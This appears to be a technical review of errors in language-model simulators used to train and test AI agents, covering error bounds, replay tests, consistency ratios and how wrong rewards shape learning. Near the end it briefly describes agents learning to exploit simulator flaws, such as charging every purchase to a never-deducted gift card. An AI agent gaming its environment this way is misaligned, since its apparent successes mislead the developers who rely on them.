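The bound in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the paper gives a case that reaches it. In the true environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a probability ε at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The worst case is thus a mistake that permanently removes all reward. The paper concludes that further progress has to come from how developers train the simulator, since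 better analysis of the gap can add little. The other option is to ask whether real mistakes resemble the worst case.

### At measured error rates, the bound is almost empty

An error rate of 2% is far below what EnvSimBench found. The table shows the results of the two formulas for GLM-5's silent-error rates, assuming each rate applies at every step.

| Error rate per step | Situation | Steps until tε reaches 1 | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ after 5 steps | After 20 steps |
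|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Worked example | 50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 6.4% | GLM-5, one step in five changes one field | 16 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 32% | GLM-5, every step changes one field | 4 | 0.85 | Above 0.99 |
| 62% | GLM-5, every step changes three fields | 2 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

A reward between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 1, so the limit on the error is uninformative once it reaches 1. With three changes per step, it reaches 1 at the second step. Counting visible errors as well, as the theory requires, would raise the limit further.

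Even these figures make the simulator look better than it is, because the tighter formula needs the maximum error rate over all states and the benchmark reports averages. Every model failed on some calls, such as verify_otp, so the relevant error rate could be close to 100% for an agent that often verifies passwords.

In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) derived a bound that uses the average error instead of the maximum. It multiplies the average error by a *mismatch factor*, based on the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a situation and how often the data contained it. If a call makes up 1% of the test steps but 30% of the agent's steps, the largest ratio is at least 30. They give the example of a helicopter model built from flights close to an expert's path. The model is accurate there, but the policy learned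 from it may fly elsewhere.

EnvSimBench could have the same mismatch, because Liu and colleagues selected its calls for variety. An agent in training will use the tools in different proportions, and those proportions will change as it learns.

None of this shows that simulated rewards are badly wrong. The actual error can be zero even when its upper limit is 1, and a simulator can get the state wrong in every rollout while the agent still makes all the right calls. To learn how wrong the rewards are, we have to look at what happens to a state error after it occurs.

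### Errors that grow, persist or fade

The bound treats every wrong state as equally wrong. A gift card with 201 dollars instead of 200 counts the same as one with 500. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured how far apart the predicted and true states are. They assumed that each step adds a new error of at most Δ and can stretch an existing gap by a factor of at most K. After n steps, the gap is at most

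Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

If K is below 1, old errors shrink and the bound on total error levels off at Δ/(1 − K). If K equals 1, old errors persist and the bound grows linearly. If K is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. With Δ = 1 and 20 steps, the bound is about 2 for K = 0.5, exactly 20 for K = 1 and about 6,650 for K = 1.5.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra observed this difference in experiments. They trained neural networks to predict one step of various physical and mathematical systems, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. In simple stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves, the error soon settled at a constant level. As the systems approached instability, accuracy quickly deteriorated. The system's behaviour affected the size and shape of the error more than the choice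 of model did.

Most databases don't damp errors this way. If the simulated stock count is too high by three, an ordinary order deducts the same number from the true and simulated counts, so the gap stays at three and K = 1. An update that sets the stock to 10 closes the gap, so K = 0 for that field. Rules with thresholds can turn a small gap into a larger error. If the true stock is one lamp and the simulated stock is two, an order for two lamps should fail but succeeds in the simulation, creating an order, a payment and a delivery that exist only there. A smooth growth factor describes such rules poorly, because an error can have no effect for fifty steps and then change the course of the rollout in one.

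Good single-step predictions also do not guarantee good long ones. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) compared four types of model on simulated physics and other tasks. MoSim, which computes each state only from the one before it, had a relatively low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The other three models' errors grew less as the predictions got longer. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. Similarly, in a customer-service rollout, some earlier mistakes can no longer spread once an order has shipped and the tools reject further changes to it.

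### Can a simulator correct itself?

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) describes two models with the same single-step errors but very different long-term behaviour. The models had to predict each image of a small shooting game from the previous one. Both sometimes misplaced the targets' moving bullseyes, because a single image does not show which way a bullseye is moving.

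The first model had the lowest single-step error possible for its type. But when it continued from its own images, the misplaced bullseye produced an image unlike any in its training data. This led to more errors, and after a few steps whole targets tended to disappear. The second model made the same mistakes when it started from a real image, but it gave sensible predictions from a flawed one and remained useful for planning. Talvitie had trained such models by running them alongside the true environment and teaching them to predict the correct next state from their own wrong one.

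A language model is less likely to break down like the first model, because a stock of four lamps looks as normal as a stock of one. But for the same reason, nothing in the wrong state prompts a correction. To find the error, the simulator would have to compare the stock with the orders and notice that three lamps were left out of the calculation.

Correcting an error after it has surfaced makes the simulator contradict itself. If it reports four lamps in the third call and one in the fourth, the agent sees three lamps disappear for no reason. The state is right again, but the real shop would never produce such a contradiction. A simulator that avoids contradictions will keep the error instead, as the one in the tissue-box rollout did. It is therefore best to correct a mistake while it is still dormant, although that is also when it is hardest to notice.

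### Repeated mistakes

The 0.33 figure is based on the assumption that mistakes are independent, but they probably are not when a language model handles the same tool repeatedly. Correlated errors can make the outcome better or worse.

Suppose that 2% of all simulated steps are wrong and each rollout has 20 steps. If the mistakes are concentrated in rollouts where every step is wrong, only 2% of rollouts contain mistakes. If no rollout has more than one mistake, 40% do. The average error rate is 2% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from a single-step benchmark how many rollouts to distrust.

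Within a rollout, repetition often makes the error larger. If a simulator never deducts ordered lamps from stock, its count gets further off with every order, and after five orders for two lamps each, it reports ten lamps too many. Errors that vary in direction tend to grow less, because deducting one lamp too many on some orders partly cancels deducting one too few on others. The missing side effects in EnvSimBench suggest consistent errors, since a model that overlooks a rule in a tool's code may well overlook it again, though the benchmark did not test repeated calls within a rollout.

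Different models can also make the same mistake. For example, four of them gave the returned equipment the same invented status, and a developer who ran several simulators and accepted the majority's answer would have stored it. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that the state is right, especially when they all rely on the same assumptions about how such systems usually work.

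### Errors that never matter

An error changes the result only if a later rule or lookup uses the wrong field before another call overwrites it and this alters the agent's actions or reward, or if the final test checks the field directly. If only a fraction c of errors meets these conditions, the same argument gives a bound with cε in place of ε, because the other errors leave the reward unchanged. With a 6.4% error rate over 20 steps, the original bound is 1.28, which is too large to be informative. If one error in ten affected the result, the bound would fall to about 0.13.

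EnvSimBench does not measure c, and no single value would apply to every task. If the second customer in the shop had wanted one lamp, the true and simulated shops would both have accepted the order, and the wrong stock count would have stayed harmless for longer. Whether the error affects the result also depends on the final test. A test that checks only whether the customer received a confirmation would miss the error, while one that compares the whole database, as in τ-bench, would find it even if no call had used the wrong count.

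*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) also argues that simulators in general should be faithful to the parts of the state that are relevant to decisions, and do not have to reproduce the world exhaustively. In a physical system, the position of a door may matter more than the texture of a wall. In a database, it is harder to tell in advance which fields are relevant. The missing log entry after return_equipment may never matter, unless the next customer disputes a late fee and the agent opens the log to see when the equipment came back.

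## How can drift over a whole rollout be measured?

To measure drift, a researcher has to let the simulator continue from its own output and compare the result with a real environment. EnvSimBench did not do this. The usual method is a replay test, which runs the actions an agent chose in simulation through the real environment and counts how many tasks they still solve. Replay tests have revealed large failures that one-step scores did not show, but they measure only outcomes. Comparing the simulated and true states at every step would measure drift directly, but no published study appears to report such a comparison for LLM simulators.

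### Accuracy on true and simulated histories

In a one-step test, the simulator continues a real history. In training, it continues a history that it wrote itself. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how neural networks memorise sequences, gives a version of the previous section's formula in which the error rate can vary from step to step. If εⱼ is the chance that step j is wrong when all earlier steps were right, the chance that all k steps are right is

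(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₖ).

Each factor is conditional on the history so far being correct, so one-step tests can in principle measure all of them. These tests cannot measure what happens after the first mistake, because the simulator's input then includes a history that was not in the tests.

An average error rate also doesn't show which steps are difficult. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this point about text generation, and groups words by how much they depend on distant context instead of giving them all the same error rate. Simulated tool replies also differ in how much they depend on earlier steps. The reply to a stock lookup may depend on an order from twenty steps earlier, while the reply to a change of address may depend only on the call itself.

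In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as models predict further ahead. They asked models to predict the same observation in a recorded rollout from each of one to ten steps earlier, given the actions in between. Because the target stays the same, a lower score at ten steps cannot come from a harder target. In ScienceWorld, a text game about laboratory tasks, a model that used each prediction as input for the next scored 94.5 out of 100 for correct facts at one step and 73.7 at ten.

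Some of this decline would occur even if mistakes did not build on each other. A second model predicted the target directly from the starting history and the list of actions, without reading its own earlier predictions, and its score still fell from 97.0 to 79.6. Predicting further ahead is harder because more has changed since the last real observation. An agent's training environment cannot use this direct method to avoid relying on its own predictions, because the agent chooses each action only after reading the previous reply.

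The same researchers also planted an error in CEO-Bench, a business simulation. They added a false fact to the model's written summary of the company, saying that an outside shock was draining $5,000 a week. The model that fed its predictions back scored 8 to 14 points lower at every distance from one step to ten. A false fact about something the score did not cover made almost no difference. The damage persisted but did not grow exponentially, much like the wrong stock count in the lamp example.

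### The replay test

These experiments use recorded actions, so they leave out the agent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, put it back. They ran each agent in the real environment and in a simulator, then took the actions from the simulated run and executed them in the real environment. This gives three success rates:

- **Real**: the agent acts in the real environment.
- **WM** (world model): the agent acts in the simulator, which also decides whether it has succeeded.
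- **W2R** (world model to real): the real environment executes the actions from the simulated run.

The *Consistency Ratio* compares the last of these with the first:

CR = W2R / Real.

The researchers used four environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (which they call SciWorld), TextWorld and WebShop. TextWorld generates text adventures, and WebShop is an online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that meets a list of requirements. For each environment, the researchers trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to act as the simulator. The training data was 40,000 to 70,000 rollouts by GPT-4o in the real environment. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed cupboards.

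The table shows averages over seven agents, next to the simulator's one-step accuracy on real histories.

| Environment | One-step exact match | Real | Simulated | Replay | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

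TextWorld scores below WebShop on one-step accuracy but far above it on replay. With a one-step accuracy of 70.6%, only about 3% of ten-step TextWorld rollouts would match the real game word for word, yet 92% of the tasks succeeded on replay. TextWorld can describe the same room in many ways, so most of the mismatches were probably harmless. WebShop's mismatches were more serious because the simulator had to invent search results without access to the catalogue. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's CR rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

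A simulator without this training can do much worse. Long and colleagues tested a prompt-only simulator, the kind that accepted the invalid command in the tissue-box rollout. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 93% of tasks in the real game and 97% in the simulator, but only 3% on replay, for a CR of 0.03. In SciWorld, simulated success was 92.5% and replay success was 45%. Judged by simulated success rates alone, the simulator would have seemed slightly easy but otherwise sound.

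### What the Consistency Ratio hides

The averages in the table are ratios of average success rates, so agents that succeed more often count for more. GPT-4o-mini solved 6% of WebShop tasks in the real shop and 1% on replay, a CR of 0.16, but this hardly lowers the average of 0.67. If every agent counted equally, the average would be 0.59.

CR can also be low for different reasons. On WebShop, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 21.1% of real runs, 12.2% of simulated runs and 12.2% of replays. Its CR of 0.58 seems to be low because the simulator stopped the agent from solving tasks that it could solve in the real shop. The simulated and replayed rates are equal, so the low CR doesn't point to false successes. Li and colleagues' later survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describes CR as the share of simulated successes that also succeed in reality. That is a different quantity, and for GPT-4.1 it could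 be as high as 1.

Simulators can also miss successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.6% of SciWorld tasks in the simulator but 58.0% on replay, so in at least 12.4% of runs its actions solved the task but the simulator did not mark it as solved.

CR's most important weakness is that it does not measure whether the same tasks succeed. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same Qwen-based simulators and 200 tasks per environment. On WebShop, the agent Qwen3-8B solved 29 tasks in the real shop and 24 on replay. This gives a fairly high CR of 0.83, even though only 10 tasks were solved both times.

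| | Solved on replay | Failed on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the real shop | 10 | 19 |
| Failed in the real shop | 14 | 157 |

The 14 new successes largely cancel the 19 lost ones. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues use the *Pairwise Consistency Ratio*, which counts only the tasks that the agent solved in the real environment:

pairwise CR = (tasks solved both in the real environment and on replay) / (tasks solved in the real environment).

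For Qwen3-8B, the pairwise ratio is 10/29, or 0.345. If the two sets of successes were independent, the expected overlap would be 3.5 tasks, so the simulator preserved some information about which tasks succeed, but much less than a CR of 0.83 suggests. The 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from about 0.20 to 0.53, because there are only 29 real successes.

However, much of this loss was not silent, because a developer could immediately see in the logs that runs were reaching the 50-step limit. In simulated WebShop, 84% of Qwen3-8B's runs did so. Four other Qwen agents reached the limit in 82–97% of simulated runs and never in the real shop. Huang and colleagues attribute this in one place to the simulator failing to reproduce the signal that completes a purchase, and in another to the agent looping on long pages. Among the runs that ended normally, the pairwise CR was 0.714, but there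 were at most 14 of these runs, and their tasks may have been easier.

TextWorld gives better evidence of hidden failure. Qwen3-32B solved 97% of tasks in the real game and 100% in the simulator, but only 49% when its simulator actions were replayed in the real game. The simulator therefore reported success in 102 of 200 tasks where the same actions failed on replay, and these failures were not visible in the simulated success rate.

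The result depends on the agent as well as the simulator. With the same simulator and tasks, GPT-5 solved 100% on replay and GPT-4o 99%. Li and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern and suggested that weaker agents act differently from the GPT-4o rollouts the simulator was trained on. Qwen3-32B is not weak at TextWorld, but it may still phrase its commands differently, and a simulator that accepts a command the real game rejects would produce this kind of failure. A CR measured with one agent is therefore poor evidence of the CR with another agent, even on the same simulator.

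### False successes and the ranking of agents

Small agents can look far more capable in a simulator than they are. In TextWorld, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B solved 85 of 200 tasks in the simulator but not in the real game, and Qwen3-1.7B solved 69. They report these as false-positive rates of 42.5% and 34.5%, and write that the tasks fail when replayed. But the counts match the results when the agents played the real game themselves, where the smaller agent solved no tasks and the larger one solved 3.5%. The counts therefore show that the simulator overstated the agents' ability, but not how many of the successful action sequences from the simulator would have failed on replay.

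For evaluating agents, the relevant comparison is with real runs. Someone testing the two models only in the simulator would have measured success rates of 42.5% for the smaller model and 37.5% for the larger, and wrongly concluded that the smaller one was useful and better than the larger. The simulator was less misleading for stronger agents, and its ranking of all agents still agreed fairly well with the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.85 on TextWorld and 0.95 on WebShop. A simulator can therefore be good enough to rank agents of very different strength while giving misleading success rates for the weak ones.

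Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, counted false successes by taking rollouts from the *From Word to World* simulator for WebShop and replaying them in the real shop. They replayed 9,216 rollouts from nine stages of training, and the simulator had reported the wrong outcome for 4.4–14.0% of them, depending on the stage. False successes were 3 to 11 times as common as *false failures*, in which the simulator reports failure but the actions succeed in the real shop. In ALFWorld, false failures were more common, with 97 compared to 45 false successes, so simulator errors don't always lean towards success.

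The rate can also change during training. As one agent trained in the simulator, its false successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 rollouts between the 30th and 75th updates. A replay test from before training would have missed most of them.

### Does the agent still make the same choice?

Replay gives one result per rollout and does little to identify which simulated reply caused a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a score for single replies, the *Behavior Consistency Reward*, or BehR. It compares how likely the agent is to take the next action after the simulated reply with how likely it is after the real one. They designed BehR for training simulators, but it can also serve as a measure.

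The calculation needs a recorded real step, the action a that followed it, and a fixed language model called the reference agent. Given the history h and an observation o, the reference agent assigns a probability to each token of a, a token being a word or part of one. The average log-probability over the |a| tokens is

ℓ(o) = (1/|a|) log π(a | h, o),

where π is the reference agent's probability for the whole action. BehR compares this value for the simulated observation ô and the real one o:

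BehR = −|ℓ(ô) − ℓ(o)|.

The best possible score is 0. Suppose the recorded action is a click on a certain product, and the reference agent assigns its tokens a typical probability of 0.8 after the real page but 0.2 after the simulated one. The gap is log 0.8 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.39, so BehR is −1.39. For training, the researchers convert this to a score between 0 and 1 by taking its exponential, which gives 0.25. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the score also drops when the simulated page makes the recorded action more likely than the real page does.

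To compare BehR with other scores, Huang and colleagues made two shortened versions of 100 real observations. One left out text that did not matter for the next action, and the other left out the object the agent needed. A useful score should be lower for the second version.

| Score | Irrelevant text removed | Needed object removed |
|---|---|---|
| BehR, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Same action chosen | 0.60 | 0.37 |
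| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The three scores that compare only the content of the observations get the order wrong. A page that has lost one product still shares nearly all its words with the original, even if that product was the only one worth buying. Exact match gives 0 in both cases. Checking whether an agent chooses the same action gets the order right, but its yes-or-no result gives less information about small changes.

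BehR is computed from one recorded action, so when several actions are good, it can miss a change that makes a different one more attractive. Harmless changes can also lower the score. Shuffling the contents of an observation lowered it to 0.67, below the score for removing irrelevant text. BehR's most important limitation is that it cannot detect a silent error when it happens. If the simulated reply equals the real one, both log-probabilities are the same and BehR is 0, whatever the simulator has done to the state. As with FM, only a separate score for the state, such as CM, can catch the error before a later reply reveals it.

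### Weaknesses of replay

A replay fixes the agent's actions in advance, so the agent cannot react when the real shop refuses an order, as in the lamp example. In Mao and colleagues' replays, if the real shop doesn't recognise an action, such as a click on a missing option, the page stays the same and the replay moves on to the next recorded action. This rule is reasonable, but the later actions may then make no sense, and the run can fail because of a mistake that the agent would have corrected.

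Replay success therefore measures how reliable the simulated rollouts are, not how well the agent would do in the real environment. In TextWorld, Qwen3-32B's success rate was 49% on replay and 97% when it could read the real replies. The agent can play the game well, but its simulated rollouts are unreliable, which matters if a developer wants to train on them.

Replay also misses errors that leave the outcome unchanged. Mao and colleagues examined 512 rollouts from an agent's training in simulated WebShop. In 456 of them (89%), the real shop at some point offered different options to click on from those in the simulation, but only 11 outcomes (2%) changed. Comparing the pages would reveal these mismatches.

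These figures give a first idea of c, the fraction of errors that matter. About 2.4% of the rollouts with a mismatch had a different outcome. This probably understates the harm, because a failed rollout usually still fails after correction, and 194 of the 512 rollouts had no final score from the simulator and counted as failures. The figure also counts rollouts with wrong replies, whereas c applies to single errors, including silent ones. Even so, it shows that a simulator can differ from the real environment in most rollouts and give the right reward in nearly all of them.

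Replay also needs a baseline, because even in the real environment an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on each of 58 tasks and no chance on the rest. It would solve about 29 tasks per run, as Qwen3-8B did on WebShop, but a second real run would repeat only about half of those successes. A perfect simulator would then have a pairwise CR of about 0.5, and a measured value of 0.345 would be much less alarming. To find the baseline, researchers would have to run each agent twice in the real environment and compute the same ratio between the two runs. Neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report doing this.

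Huang and colleagues reduced the randomness by making the agents always choose their most likely next word, but a baseline is still needed. In the control for their deletion test, where nothing was deleted, the score for choosing the same action was only 0.74 instead of the expected 1, so some disagreement, whatever the cause, appeared without any simulator error.

Small differences in wording can also change an agent's path. In one TextWorld task, Qwen3-8B had to fetch a lettuce from a refrigerator and put it on the stove. Its first seven actions were the same in the real game and in a simulator based on Llama 3.1, and the replies were equivalent for the task. At the eighth step, it put the lettuce on the stove in the real game and won. In the simulator, it walked south into the living room, and when it tried to go back north, the simulator replied that there was no way through. It then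 wandered until it reached the step limit. The simulator got the map wrong, but only after the agent had chosen a different action. A second baseline, in which the real game's replies are reworded without changing their meaning, would show how many failures come from wording alone.

Comparing the agent's actions step by step doesn't solve this problem. When Huang and colleagues lined up real and simulated runs in TextWorld, GPT-4o took the same action in 80% of steps and Qwen3-8B in 31%. Yet 99% of GPT-4o's real successes and 68% of Qwen3-8B's survived replay. There are often several ways to complete a task, and one extra look around the room shifts every later action by a step.

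### Comparing the states directly

A more direct test, which follows the definition of silent divergence exactly, would run the simulator and the executor side by side from the same state. The agent reads only the simulator's replies, but each action it chooses goes to both. After each action, the researcher compares the two states and the two replies, then continues without correcting the simulator.

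For each rollout, the test gives two times:

T_state = the first step after which the states differ

T_reply = the first step at which the replies differ

If the states differ first, the delay T_reply − T_state is the number of steps the error stays hidden from someone who can see both replies. In the lamp example, the states differ after the first call and the replies differ at the third, so the delay is two steps.

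A graph of T_state would show the share of rollouts in which the two states are still equal after each step. Rollouts have different lengths, so the researcher has to be careful with those that end early. One that ends after eight steps without an error shows only that its first error would have come later. The standard solution from survival analysis, the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, counts only the rollouts still running and still correct. If nⱼ such rollouts reach step j and dⱼ of them diverge there, the estimated share still correct after t steps is

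(1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

This is the formula from *ROTE* with measured rates in place of the εⱼ. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts diverge at the first step, another 20 end there without diverging, and 7 of the remaining 70 diverge at the second step. The estimated probability that a rollout gets through two steps without diverging is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The same method works for the delay before an error surfaces, since some rollouts end before that happens.

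A second version of the test would restore the true state after every step, much as the comparison in *MCP-Persona* does. If the simulator makes more errors per step on the same actions without these resets, the difference shows how much its earlier mistakes add to its error rate.

Two practical problems remain. As with CM, the researcher has to decide which mismatches, such as those in timestamps, are harmless. And a simulator that works from the transcript has no stored state to compare, so the researcher would have to copy the transcript, use the copy to ask the simulator how many lamps are in stock, compare the answer with the executor's, and discard the copy so that the question does not affect the rollout. This would catch an error before the agent asks about the stock, although the simulator might answer differently when the agent asks later.

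Some existing studies come close to measuring this drift. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues ran every action in both the real shop and the simulator. The agent saw the simulated pages, but the simulator predicted each page from the real history, so its errors could not build up in the usual way. The experiment produced a real and a simulated page at every step, but they used these pages to study training. Wang, Gao and colleagues let errors build up and reported accuracy at each distance into the rollout, but they scored only the predicted observations.

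*World Reasoning Arena* (PAN Team, 2026) scores the quality of each round of a generated video and penalises models whose scores move away from their first-round score. This method needs no executor, but it only measures whether quality stays steady, so a simulator that sells the same lamps twice and remains consistent afterwards would not be penalised.

The side-by-side test needs an executor, which the environments behind EnvSimBench already have. Running the executor alongside a simulator would increase a rollout's compute only slightly, because the language models account for most of it.

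## How do simulator errors change what an agent learns?

A simulator error changes what an agent learns if it makes some actions look better or worse than others. GRPO only compares rollouts with each other, so an error that shifts every reward equally has no effect. But an error that hides the consequences of skipping a check, or makes the check fail, can teach the agent to skip it, and more training then strengthens the wrong habit. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent copies the decisions in the simulated rollouts, including those that worked only because of a simulator error.

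### Eight rollouts of one task

Another invented shop keeps its lamps in two warehouses. The agent sells three of the four lamps in the north warehouse and then has to get two lamps to a second customer by tomorrow. The shop accepts orders for out-of-stock lamps but delivers them late, and the confirmation doesn't mention the delay. A careful agent checks the stock, sees that the north warehouse has only one lamp left, and orders from the south warehouse.

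Suppose GRPO compares eight rollouts of this task, and the agent checks the stock in only four of them. In the real shop, all four of these succeed. Of the other four, three order from the north and fail, and one happens to order from the south and succeeds. Five of the eight rollouts get a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A success then scores (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and a failure scores (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29.

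Now a simulator replaces the shop and fails to deduct the first three lamps. Both warehouses seem to have enough, so all eight rollouts succeed. Every reward equals the average, every score is 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

In a third version, the simulator also rejects one of the lookups, falsely reporting that the product does not exist, and the agent gives up. Three of the four rollouts with a check now succeed, compared with all of the four without one.

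| Environment | Successes with check | Successes without check | Average score with check | Average score without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shop | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Simulator omits the deduction | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator also rejects one lookup | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.38 | +0.38 |

In the last row, training makes the agent less likely to check. The silent error removed the reason for checking, so one visible error was enough to discourage it.

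The rollout with the rejected lookup scores −2.65, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a rare failure. Li and colleagues used groups of 16 rollouts, in which a single failure would score −3.87. As an agent gets better at the simulated task, nearly all rollouts succeed in more of its groups. Simulator mistakes can then cause a growing share of the remaining failures, and so shape more of what the agent learns.

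### Random and systematic errors

One rejected lookup in one group could be bad luck, so we need the average over many groups to see what an agent learns in the long run.

Let p be the real success rate of a habit, such as checking the stock. Suppose the simulator counts a fraction f of real successes as failures and a fraction g of real failures as successes. The expected reward in simulation is

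p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + (1 − f − g)p.

If f and g are the same for both habits and add up to less than 1, the better habit still has the higher expected reward. With f = g = 0.2, the success rate with a check falls from 1 to 0.8, and the rate without one rises from 0.25 to 0.35, so the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.45. In one group of eight, the standard error of the gap is about 0.31, so chance can hide it. Over 100 groups, the standard error falls to 0.03, so random errors of this kind slow learning but average out.

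Errors are systematic if f or g differs between the habits. The missing deduction turns every failure without a check into a success, so g = 1 for skipping the check. If the simulator also rejects a quarter of all lookups, f = 0.25 for checking and 0 for skipping. With more rollouts, the estimated success rates then converge on the wrong values, 0.75 for checking and 1 for skipping. The rejections are systematic even if their timing is unpredictable, because only an agent that looks things up encounters them.

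Conversely, an error can occur in every rollout and do no harm. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for each success and 0.2 for each failure, instead of 1 and 0. GRPO's scores stay the same, because subtracting the average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. The missing deduction also occurred in all eight rollouts, but it affected learning because it changed the reward of only three.

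EnvSimBench gives some evidence that simulator errors are systematic. Several models made the same mistakes, and Liu and colleagues found that models omit newly created records much more often than changes to existing ones. A simulator with this tendency will tend to leave out an action's negative consequences when they should appear as new records, such as a fee or a debt. The researchers did not train an agent to test whether such errors bias its behaviour. The errors would do so only if they also favoured some of the agent's actions over others and affected the reward.

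### Three sources of reward

Whether an error affects the reward depends on where the reward comes from. It can come from a model that judges the transcript, a test of the simulated state, or a test in the executor.

For office tasks, Li and colleagues gave their transcript judge the complete interaction history and told it not to rely on the agent's claim to have finished. For customer-service tasks, the judge also received the company's rules, and a rollout could fail for breaking them even if the customer got what they wanted. These precautions help against false claims by the agent, but not against false replies from the simulator. A judge that reads "Order confirmed" cannot tell that the lamps were out of stock. The judge was also the simulator, so it may share the assumptions that led to the errors.

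A test of the simulated state checks the simulator's records instead. It also misses the late delivery, because those records show the lamps were in stock. In other cases, it penalizes an agent for the simulator's omissions. If the test checks for the verification flag that three models left out in the verify_otp example, an agent that did everything correctly would get a reward of 0.

A test that compares the whole database would be even harsher. GLM-5 got the new state right on 64% of the calls that changed one field. If a task needs five such calls and the errors are independent, all five updates would be right in about 11% of rollouts (0.64⁵), so a flawless agent would fail the test about nine times out of ten.

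A test in the executor runs the agent's actions in the real shop, so it detects the late delivery whether or not the simulator wrote the flag. In the lamp example, however, it still teaches the agent to skip the stock check. The four agents that checked the stock read that the north had four lamps, so they all ordered there, and in the real shop all four orders arrive late. Of the four agents that skipped the check, one happened to choose the south and succeeded. Checking therefore succeeds in 0 of 4 rollouts and skipping in 1 of 4, with average scores of −0.38 and +0.38.

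The agent learns to skip the check even though all of these rewards are correct, because the simulated lookup returns a false number and is therefore useless. Correct rewards prevent false successes, but they cannot keep false observations from affecting what the agent learns.

| What happens in the rollout | Judge of the transcript | Test of the simulated state | Test in the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
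| The simulator omits the deduction, and the agent orders without checking | Hides the error | Hides the error | Catches the late delivery |
| The simulator omits the deduction, and the agent checks and reads a false number | Hides the error | Hides the error | Catches the late delivery, but punishes the check |
| The simulator omits the flag after a correct call | Hides the error, without harm to the reward | Punishes the correct call | Rewards the correct call |

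Liu and colleagues describe the reward as "intact" when a correct reply hides a wrong state, but they also warn of corrupted reward signals. The first row of the table shows how these can both be true. A transcript judge gives a reward that fits the transcript but not what would have happened in the real shop.

### Selection of overestimated policies

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high reward in the simulator, which can include exploiting errors. If the simulator never deducts purchases from a gift card's balance, an agent that charges every purchase to the card will complete more simulated tasks than one that asks for a second payment method.

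Selection can favour overestimated policies even if the simulator is accurate on average. Suppose ten policies all succeed in 50% of real tasks, and the simulator misjudges each policy's success rate by a fixed amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking policy will then appear to succeed about 65% of the time. Running more rollouts of each policy does not help, because the simulator's error for that policy stays the same.

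There is a limit on how much this can cost. Let V(π) be the real value of policy π, such as its success rate, and V̂(π) its value in the simulator. Let π\* be the policy that is best in reality and π̂ the one that is best in the simulator. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, split the loss from choosing π̂ into three parts:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

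The middle part cannot be positive, because no policy beats π̂ in the simulator. The other two are errors in the simulator's estimates, so if no estimate is off by more than e,

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2e.

For example, the simulator might estimate a 60% success rate for a policy that really succeeds 70% of the time, and slightly over 60% for one that really succeeds 50% of the time. Each estimate is off by about 10 points, but choosing the policy with the higher estimate lowers the real success rate by 20 points. With a 2% error rate per step and rollouts of 20 steps, the limit on e was 0.33, so the loss could be as high as 0.66. The proof also shows that only errors on π\* and π̂ matter. The simulator can be badly wrong about every other policy without causing any loss, as long as none of them has the highest estimate.

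A low value error is therefore enough for a good result, and *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) partly answers whether it is also necessary. It proves that directly transferring the simulator's best policy cannot, in general, efficiently bring the real loss below the order of the simulator's error. A particular simulator can still have errors that don't affect the result.

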